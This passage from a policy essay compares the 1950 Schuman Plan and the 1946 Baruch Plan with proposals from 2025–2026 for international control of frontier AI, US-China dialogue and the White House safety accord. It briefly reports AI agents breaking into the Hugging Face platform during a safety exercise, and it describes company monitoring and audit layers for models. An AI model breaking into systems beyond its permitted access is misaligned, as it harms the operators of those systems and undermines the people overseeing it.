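The author cites the Community to show that states can build such a body quickly. The Six signed their treaty eleven months after Schuman's declaration, and the institutions began work about fifteen months later. The author argues that an imminent threat could make states move even faster. But the Six were quick partly because they went ahead without Britain, the largest producer. The High Authority also had trouble using its power to restrict output, which is the power that matters most here. When it asked for coal quotas in 1959, the ministers refused.

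The plan's widening reach is a further problem. The author criticises inspection schemes for assuming that dangerous AI will always need a few huge, visible clusters, when better methods may already multiply what a fixed stock of chips can do by about ten every year. If that rate held, a model that needed 100,000 chips today would need about 100 of the same chips in three years. The author would therefore lower the threshold as methods improve, so that the IOCCR's monopoly covers more and more research. The IOCCR would begin by supervising a few giant sites and might soon have to supervise ordinary server rooms. The plan would probably give some years of control, but it is much harder to see how that control would last.

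#### How the leading state would come in

The United States has the most to give up, so the author relies on other states to press it. France and Britain would begin, perhaps with a small European coalition that stayed open to new members. They would make their nuclear forces harder to disable and announce, in deliberately vague terms, that developing AI past certain points outside a common framework would threaten their security. If warnings, trade restrictions and sabotage all failed, they could still launch a missile strike on a data centre.

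The author argues that the United States would lose more by refusing, because a rival that feared American dominance might attack before the United States achieved it. This argument assumes that American leaders would believe the threat and that a strike by an ally would not set off a larger war. As evidence for the second assumption, the author notes that Russia has not used nuclear weapons in reply to Ukrainian strikes, but that conflict is very different. The author is unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm. If it fails, the author's second choice is an American-led alliance of democracies that pools compute and pauses before AI takes over much of AI research.

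### The middle powers' blueprint

In November 2025 Abecassis and 28 co-authors, several of them from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Paris Peace Forum, published a plan that depends on the United States only for chips. The plan is for "bridge powers", countries that have researchers, data and some compute, but not enough of them to stay at the frontier alone. This definition excludes the United States and China.

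They argue that such a country now has two bad options. If it adopts American or Chinese models, the supplier could copy its data, raise prices or cut off the service. If it holds back, its economy and armed forces fall behind. A multinational partnership would let several countries share the cost of training, which is large and doesn't depend on the number of users.

The proposed partnership would have a few core facilities, fewer than it had members. Members would contribute money, compute, data or staff and receive licences to the models, possibly in proportion to what they put in, as at CERN, the European physics laboratory. Appointed managers would run it with considerable freedom, overseen by member states. The memo sets no voting rules and no limits on the AI that members may develop at home. Members would give up money and some say over a joint project, far less than they would give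 up under the IOCCR.

#### Whether the sums add up

Abecassis and colleagues project that between 2025 and 2028 the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion to $6.6 billion, and the cost of a leading computer cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. They warn that these projections are unreliable. They compare these costs with five European "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 advanced chips each by 2027, and more than €20 billion in EU commitments. By their figures, that money would buy about one leading cluster in 2028. They accept that members would probably have to invest much more to keep up, but hope new methods will make up some of the difference, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral as firms that came near the frontier for less.

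Their figure for talent is also generous. They report that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. This includes anyone from a third country who has spent a whole career in California, and the partnership would have to persuade those people to leave.

In *The Moonshot*, Leicht doubts that new methods can replace scale. He thinks a country that wants real independence has to compete with the methods known to work, and that anything less is "sovereignty theatre". He also points out that even companies close to the frontier are struggling, and that Elon Musk's xAI has been renting its compute to a competitor, Anthropic.

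Under a strategy set out in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, a government would learn to adapt the best open models, which anyone can download, instead of trying to reach the frontier. Singapore has done this with its SEA-LION programme. The value of this advice depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Abecassis and colleagues put the lag at more than six months in one place and three months in another. They fear that it will grow, because governments will not want dangerous models released for download.

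The partnership would also depend on American goodwill. Its chips would come from American companies, at least at first, and under the proposal it might have to begin by renting compute. On 20 November 2026 President Donald Trump told reporters that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he does this, there will be less foreign compute to rent.

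In August 2026 researchers at Uppsala University (2026) were still making the case for such a partnership to Sweden. They also argued, with less emphasis on independence, that a country that only buys access to frontier models has no say in how companies train them or how fast those companies proceed.

Some authors want middle powers to pool their influence to stop superintelligence altogether. A paper that eva b introduced on the forum LessWrong recommends that they do this through a binding agreement, and does not assume that the superpowers will cooperate at first. She describes the alternative as siding with one superpower and hoping that it respects its allies once it has won.

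### What the United States refused

Michael Kratsios, the American president's science and technology adviser, told the United Nations Security Council on 24 September 2025 that the United States totally rejected any attempt by international organisations to impose "centralized control and global governance" on AI (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*).

Kratsios did support some cooperation, according to the United Nations transcript of his speech. He put his trust in "the prudence and cooperation of statesmen" and in the sovereignty of nations, and he offered allies and trading partners American technology to build their own AI systems. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* connects this offer to an executive order of July 2025 that aimed at worldwide adoption of American technology and standards. Kratsios also rejected the main reason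 for an international authority, dismissing "so-called existential risk", the fear that AI could destroy or permanently disempower humanity, as an ideological fixation.

The United States rejected international oversight of AI in a speech at the UN General Assembly. In August 2025 the Assembly had set up a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI governance, neither of which could bind a state. The UN's technology envoy replied to the speech that regulation would stay with sovereign states, according to *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* notes that the United States had previously struck a different tone on the subject, and that states were divided over whether the Security Council had any role in governing AI.

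Kratsios repeated the refusal at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, saying that AI could not lead to a better future "if it is subject to bureaucracies and centralized control" (Daily Tribune, *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). The White House's summary, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), pairs the rejection of global governance with the pursuit of "real AI sovereignty". In the summary, sovereignty means that a country runs its own AI on American equipment, whereas Abecassis and colleagues use the word to mean freedom from dependence on that equipment.

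### The accord with the companies

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump now prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the other signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI.

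Each company promised four layers of control. It would monitor its models during training and after release, particularly for dangerous skills in hacking, biology and chemistry, and make sure they did not break into other systems. An internal team would check that the monitoring worked, and an outside auditor or evaluator would check it again. A committee of independent board members would receive the reports and make sure the problems were fixed.

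Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It also did not set up a common, government-appointed auditor or choose a testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). The companies will meet to agree standards among themselves.

In the accord, the heads of the laboratories also jointly wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Such a law would bind companies in the United States, but it would place no obligation on the American government towards any other state, and Congress could repeal it. The accord gives foreign governments no right to see the audits, even though people all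 over the world use the models. In 2023 Brockman had called for international inspectors who could have restricted what OpenAI released, but the accord he signed in 2026 does not provide for inspectors from any government.

### China, and the channel for accidents

China's position sounds like the opposite of the American one. Ma Zhaoxu, its executive vice foreign minister, spoke just before Kratsios in the Security Council and said the UN should play "a central role in global AI governance". He welcomed the panel and the dialogue, noted that China had proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, and promised developing countries 200 training programmes on AI and the digital economy.

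He proposed very little that would constrain China, though. He wanted norms and standards "based on broad consensus", and a large state can usually block consensus. He also asked countries to remove "artificially imposed technological barriers", by which he presumably meant above all the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Nothing in his statement would have opened a Chinese data centre to inspectors. In 2025 the two governments differed mostly over where states should talk and who should get the chips.

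In May 2026, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue between their governments on AI, which the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed (TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). When Xi visited Washington in late September, they added a channel for reporting AI accidents (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed both the dialogue and the channel in a statement, and said the next round of talks would be in November (Mint's *US-China AI hotline*). Two days later, a ministry spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" and repeated that the UN should have the central role (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

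In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected the channel to cover cases in which an AI agent, a program that acts on its own, broke into computers in either country. This had already happened in the United States in 2026, when nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Triolo said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

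In such an arrangement, a government gives up some secrecy about its failures but still makes every decision about what its companies may build, and it can stop reporting when it likes. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

#### November 2026

Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, quotes a speech in which Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described the American aims (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Besides the warnings, he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He had earlier mentioned keeping dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and other non-state groups.

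Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The next day Bessent said that the presidents had agreed always to involve people in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The Chinese account was vaguer, which makes it harder to hold either side to the agreement. According to the state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said only that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

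Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He gave no details, and KJZZ does not report what the guardrails would cover or when the governments would negotiate them. He said of AI that "it may be too super". Fourteen months earlier, Kratsios had treated such worries as an obstacle to progress, so the American view of the danger had changed. The United States was still refusing an international authority, since "the two of us" leaves no room for a third party that could overrule either government. It was accepting intergovernmental arrangements but refusing supranational ones, as Britain did with the Coal and Steel Community in 1954.

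The rivalry between the United States and China continued. A rule further restricting China's access to advanced American chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). On his return, Trump said that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and could accept selling it none.

### The European Union and Britain

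The EU has gone furthest towards a binding authority, although only for its own market. Its AI Act of 2024 puts duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the Union, and the most capable models carry heavier duties. The European Commission enforces these duties and can impose fines that no member government can veto. The Act applies to American companies that sell in Europe, so a supranational body already has some power over frontier AI. But the Commission cannot decide who trains a model in Texas or how much compute they use, and only about 5 per cent of the world's compute is in the Union.

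EU members have been more willing than the United States to support common global rules for AI. Denmark told the Security Council in September 2025 that it supported "a cohesive global framework for AI governance" and human control over weapons that use AI. It did not say whether the framework should be binding.

Agreements that include all these governments have been weak. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that in mid-2026 the G7 invited the heads of AI companies to its summit at Évian, and the UN gathered its 193 members in Geneva for the first session of the new dialogue. In September the G20, which includes China, Britain and the EU, issued *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which begins with productivity, industry and growth. The G20's members also endorsed a non-binding American-backed text that year, the Carolina Principles, which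 encourages governments to regulate AI sector by sector and avoid creating new regulators.

Britain has preferred voluntary cooperation. In November 2023 it hosted the first summit on frontier AI safety at Bletchley Park, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration. They recognised that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm and promised to study the risks together, but took on no binding obligations. Britain also founded an institute that tests models with the consent of the companies that make them.

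At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Britain and the United States declined to sign the final declaration, which China, France and the EU supported. A British spokesperson said the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security. Because the declaration was not binding and Britain's complaint was that the text was weak, the refusal tells us little about how Britain would answer a proposal for a strong authority. The deterrence strategy expresses the hope that Britain and France will lead the way to such an authority, but Britain's public record since 2023 gives little sign that it will.

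Britain has begun to pool AI resources cautiously. Abecassis and colleagues mention a project in which the University of Bristol and GENCI, France's high-performance computing agency, jointly train models on computers in both countries. Each side keeps full control of its own machines and data.

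## How far the 1950 refusal carries over to frontier AI

Britain in 1950 and the United States since 2025 each led an industry, refused to put it under a body that could overrule them, and offered looser cooperation instead. The likeness may be superficial, because governments can refuse for different reasons. Comparing the two refusals requires working out what each government stood to gain and lose.

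### When a state joins a pool

A state has good reason to join a pool when G > C + O, where G is what it expects to gain, including any influence over the pool's decisions, C is the control it loses, and O is its outside option, meaning what it can expect if it stays out. Benefits that it would enjoy either way count in both G and O, so they cancel out.

Anyone could make this condition fit any refusal by claiming afterwards that the government must have valued its control highly. The condition explains a refusal only if people estimated its terms before the decision, as British officials did in May 1950. They found the economic arguments inconclusive, so the gains and the outside option roughly balanced. Britain would also get the plan's greatest political benefit, peace between France and Germany, whether it joined or not, and Bevin wanted the plan to succeed without Britain. With so little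 to gain by joining, a moderate reluctance to lose control was enough to make Britain refuse. This is a reconstruction, since no minister set the matter out this way and the Cabinet had one afternoon to decide.

West Germany accepted the same invitation, and the condition helps to explain why. Its steel output had a legal ceiling and foreign powers supervised its industry, so it had little control to lose and poor alternatives to joining. France's alternatives were poor too, because Monnet expected the ceiling on German steel to go whatever France did.

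For the United States, the table assumes the most demanding proposal, an international body that would control most frontier chips.

| | Britain, 1950 | United States, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gains | Possibly a share of orders in bad years | Less danger from AI, if China joins too |
| Influence inside | One minister in seven, under the rules the Six later adopted | Unsettled; in one plan, three members out of ten could switch off a data centre |
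| Control given up | Some say over prices, output, tariffs and subsidies in two industries | Most of the country's frontier chips |
| Outside option | Cheap steel, markets mostly outside Europe and a probable second chance to join | About three quarters of the world's AI compute and most of the leading companies |

The American gains from a pool depend on how dangerous the government thinks AI is. Suppose it puts the chance of a disaster at 10 per cent without a pool and 4 per cent with one, and the disaster would do it 100 units of harm. The pool is then worth 6 units, and the government should accept up to that much loss of control and advantage. If China stays out and the chance falls only to 9 per cent, the pool is worth 1 unit. These numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why Kratsios's dismissal of existential risk in 2025 mattered so much, because a government that sees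 no danger would expect no such gain from a pool.

In one respect the United States has a better reason to join than Britain had. Britain could benefit from a Franco-German settlement without joining, but no pool could make AI much safer if the United States, with three quarters of the world's compute, stayed out. If American officials come to share Trump's worry that AI "may be too super", they cannot rely on other countries to make it safe without them.

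### The British reasons and their counterparts

#### Commitment before detail

The Cabinet refused in June 1950 mainly because France wanted a promise before anyone had worked out the scheme. Nobody has put the United States in that position. Kratsios rejected centralised control in principle, and supporters of a treaty on superintelligence published a full draft in 2025. Britain's refusal to join after 1951, when the scheme's details were settled, suggests that details alone would not change the American answer.

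Another version of the objection applies better to AI than it did to steel. Negotiators in Paris could find out within months how quotas and prices would work, because the industry was old and well understood. Nobody can say which computers an AI authority would need to control in five years. Under the deterrence strategy, the threshold for control falls over time, so a government would accept obligations whose extent no negotiation could settle. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, suggest keeping a central body adaptable through periodic renegotiation or sunset clauses, which end an agreement on a set date. The Six bound themselves for fifty years, which was easier to do with coal and steel.

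#### Accountability

Attlee would not hand vital industries to a body responsible to nobody, and Kratsios similarly objects to "bureaucracies and centralized control." But American voters have less control to lose than British voters did. In 1950 a minister answered in the Commons for the National Coal Board. Under the White House accord, outside auditors and committees of company directors check the most advanced models, and neither group answers to voters. Congress could change that by passing a law. A binding treaty would limit what that law could do, so Americans would be giving up a power that their representatives have mostly not used.

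#### Recent control of the industry

The nationalisation argument does not apply directly to American frontier AI, because private companies own almost all of it. It was a weak explanation for 1950 as well, since the Cabinet did not record it as a reason and the steelworks were still private. Private owners can resist international control just as firmly. Britain's steel companies disliked the binding codes that Monnet proposed in the 1950s, and the government settled for an agreement without binding codes.

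*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of five international security agreements, gives a closer American example. The United States rejected a proposed way of checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared exposing proprietary information. AI companies would likewise worry that foreign inspectors might learn how they train their models.

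On the other hand, an authority would have few companies to regulate. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, international rules could concentrate on five to ten of them. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while each export-controlled nuclear-related good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. An authority could regulate so few firms without owning them, as the High Authority did with steel companies.

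The nearest equivalent to Labour's attachment to its new state industries may be the accord of September 2026. A government that has just arranged its own supervision of an industry may not want to hand that supervision to somebody else. This is a guess, and American officials have not given it as a reason.

#### A large share of output

The American share of compute is about twice Britain's 37 per cent share of steel in 1950, which makes voting rules harder to settle. If the 1951 rule that a majority had to include a producer with 20 per cent of output applied to compute, only the United States would qualify, because China has about 15 per cent and the European Union 5. Every majority decision would need the American vote, but none would need China's. With the threshold at 15 per cent, a proposal would need the support of either the United States or China, but each could still lose to a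 coalition that included the other.

Giving each country one vote would go to the other extreme, because states with hardly any compute could decide what happened in American data centres. The International Atomic Energy Agency compromises by guaranteeing 13 of its board's 35 seats to countries with advanced nuclear technology, as Wasil and colleagues describe. An AI agency could copy this, though its members would first have to agree on how much weight to give a country with three quarters of the industry. Cihon and colleagues expect slow progress on central rules for a new technology when a few states have clearly unequal stakes in it, or when companies know much more than governments. Both conditions hold for AI.

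#### Other alliances

Ministers worried in 1950 that joining would weaken Britain's ties with the Commonwealth and the Atlantic alliance. The United States does not face the same choice, since its allies would be among the first members of most proposed pools. Its counterpart to the Commonwealth is the market of friendly countries it hopes to supply with AI systems. Such customers make it easier to stay out, as Britain's overseas steel buyers did.

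### Speed, danger and a rival

Britain was able to correct its mistake about steel, joining after more than twenty years on roughly the terms it had refused. A state that puts off an AI agreement for twenty years may not get a second chance, because by then a rival may have a lead too large to overcome, or the accident the agreement was meant to prevent may already have happened.

AI may also change faster than governments can negotiate. Cihon and colleagues note that 19 countries needed 8 months to agree a 26 per cent cut in tariffs in 1947, while 125 parties needed 91 months to agree a 38 per cent cut in the round that began in 1986. The Six were quick by these standards and had working institutions after 26 months. But if better methods brought the tenfold yearly gains that the deterrence strategy assumes, the same chips would do about 150 times as much by the time an equally quick authority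 began work.

British steelworks also posed no danger to people abroad, whereas AI can harm people who never agreed to the risk, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Outsiders therefore have a stronger claim to a say over American AI than France had over British steel, and a stronger motive to make threats over it.

This does not mean they should ask for control of chips. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) compares compute permits with carbon permits, but warns against taking the comparison too far because "Compute is not harm". Carbon warms the climate whoever emits it, while most computing does no damage. The Forum would therefore combine permits with model tests, accident reports and rules for particular uses.

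The rivalry with China is probably the most important difference. The country France most feared in 1950, West Germany, was inside the pool, and the Six could settle the future of German steel without the Soviet Union. An agreement that restrained only American companies would leave China free to catch up, and one that restrained Chinese companies too would have to let each side check on the other. The United States once proposed a similar agreement for atomic energy.

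### The atomic plan of 1946

A leading state will not necessarily refuse a supranational authority. The best evidence is the atomic plan that Eden cited against Labour in 1950, which the United States proposed while it was the only country with the bomb.

According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), a study written with AI in mind, a group of experts led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drafted a version of the plan for the State Department in March 1946, known as the Acheson–Lilienthal plan. They thought inspection alone would not work, so they proposed a United Nations authority that would own all uranium mining and every dangerous plant. It would spread the plants among countries so that no country gained too much if the scheme collapsed. According to OSTI's *International control*, an American official history, the drafters deliberately left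 out penalties to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed as US representative, changed the plan and presented it to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces his speech. The authority would still control every dangerous activity, and it alone could research atomic explosives. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", and no great power could use its Security Council veto to protect them. Once the system of control was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over what it knew about producing atomic energy.

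The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with his own plan. Countries would destroy their bombs within three months and punish violators under their own laws, and the veto would remain. His plan had no inspections, as American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* notes, and Truman refused to "throw away our gun" without them.

In December the commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto them in the Security Council, so they never took effect, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

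#### How real the offer was

There are good reasons to doubt that the United States was offering as much as it seemed. Baruch wanted an early survey of the world's uranium, which would have exposed Soviet resources while the Americans kept their bombs. The United States could then have stopped the process with little loss. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, made the same criticism at the time. He argued that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that the plan required it to show both first.

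Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had lost hope of agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. Truman called the vote "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal", but he was writing to thank Baruch for his work (Truman, in *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*). But the experts who wrote the March version seem to have believed in it, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, a later study for Congress, calls the plan an "early, serious attempt" at control.

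Stalin was no more committed to international control. He had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The Soviet position softened in November 1946, when Stalin approved a call for permanent inspection bodies, but he wanted them inside the Security Council system, where he had a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any scheme could have satisfied both sides. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to Stalin like a threat to his survival.

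#### What the atomic case changes

The Soviet refusal of the Baruch Plan fits the same condition as the British refusal, although the Soviet Union was the weaker party. Its alternative was to build its own bomb, which it tested in August 1949. Joining would have opened a closed country to inspectors working for a body that one Soviet adviser expected to be American in practice. This suggests that whether a state leads an industry matters less than how well it thinks it can do alone. The American offer is also weak evidence that a leader will accept heavy sacrifices, because Baruch postponed most of them until the last stages.

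If so, a change of mind in Washington would not be enough. China today has capable companies and good reason to distrust a body designed by Americans. Hatz (2025) reports in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that Boudreaux and colleagues think rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. They contrast the atomic plan with the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the superpowers could agree on only once each was vulnerable to the other.

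By that reasoning, the best chance for an AI agreement would come when China had nearly caught up. But Hatz also describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which races between closely matched rivals are particularly dangerous. Both sides could therefore be most tempted to cut corners just when they had most reason to sign.

One American war plan assumed that the atomic monopoly would probably last until 1956, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. British officials in 1950 did not estimate what they might lose by waiting. Two cases are too few to show that leading states usually overestimate how well they would do outside an agreement, but American officials who rely on a lead in chips have reason to check how long it will last.

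### Whether middle powers could start without the leaders

The Six could begin without Britain because together they made nearly twice as much steel as Britain did, and because the problem they wanted to solve, the future of German industry, lay within the group. Middle powers have neither advantage if their aim is to prevent dangerous AI. They have little compute, and the models they fear are mostly American or Chinese.

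Countries that pool AI development have a better chance of success if they only want to depend less on foreign suppliers. Pataki and Reddel argue in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that Europe should act soon, because catching up costs more the longer it waits. A commentary from the National University of Singapore warns that a European Union reliant on foreign models and compute could keep its formal power to write rules but lose the practical ability to decide how the systems operate. Pooling could reduce that dependence even if the resulting models were somewhat worse than the best.

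Without the leaders, the members could also write stricter rules. Cihon and colleagues describe a trade-off between the number of countries in an agreement and how much it requires of them. Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval, but the United States later left.

A middle-power pool could influence the United States mainly by making it less attractive to stay out. The World Economic Forum suggests that coalitions could recognise one another's safety audits and use revenue from compute permits to pay for auditors in countries that have none. An American company would then need only one approval to sell in many countries, and might press its own government to accept the system. The Forum also notes that carbon markets took years to get right and at first issued too many permits. Some middle powers could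 apply more direct pressure. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. But the United States could retaliate by withholding chips, which would hurt most middle powers sooner than it hurt the United States.

Britain did apply later, as Schuman had predicted, attracted by the Common Market, which covered much more than coal and steel. A shared market for audited AI might attract the United States in the same way, but a joint laboratory a year behind the frontier probably would not.

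### Arguing from precedents

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics often object that the two technologies are too different, since AI is software with thousands of ordinary uses. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without the two cases being closely alike, because it can supply terms for describing a strategic problem, show what is unlikely to work, and persuade people to take ambitious proposals seriously. The Schuman Plan can serve the first two purposes, because the 1950 papers show how a government weighed accepting an outside authority against its own prospects, but it is a poor basis for predicting what Washington will do.

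Zaidi and Dafoe treat the atomic negotiations as a single case whose outcome one large shock could have changed. They therefore advise readers to give more weight to how officials formed beliefs and responded to information than to the outcome. The same advice applies to 1950, when France might have let Britain into the talks without a prior commitment if Schuman had overruled Monnet.

They also list ways in which atomic weapons differ from AI. Everyone had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, and a country gains little from more bombs once it can survive an attack and strike back. AI has had no such demonstration, and its strategic value has no obvious limit. Coal and steel resemble AI even less, since the dispute over them was about jobs, prices and the balance between France and Germany.

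A comparison built on refusals will also make leading states look more stubborn than they are. Wasil and colleagues describe agreements that the United States joined. The chemical weapons treaty has 193 members and lets inspectors visit any of them. Under the START treaties, American and Russian inspectors made intrusive checks of each other's nuclear forces, and a joint commission settled disputes by consensus, so neither side could overrule the other. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The United States and China could copy the START arrangement for large data centres without creating a High Authority, though software would be harder to count than missiles.

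Governments also do not decide by adding up gains and losses. Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress would accept him, and Baruch rewrote the plan partly because he refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. Morrison's Cabinet had little time and was missing three senior ministers. The joining condition can show which way the pressures ran in such cases, but a different negotiator or a few more days might have changed the result.
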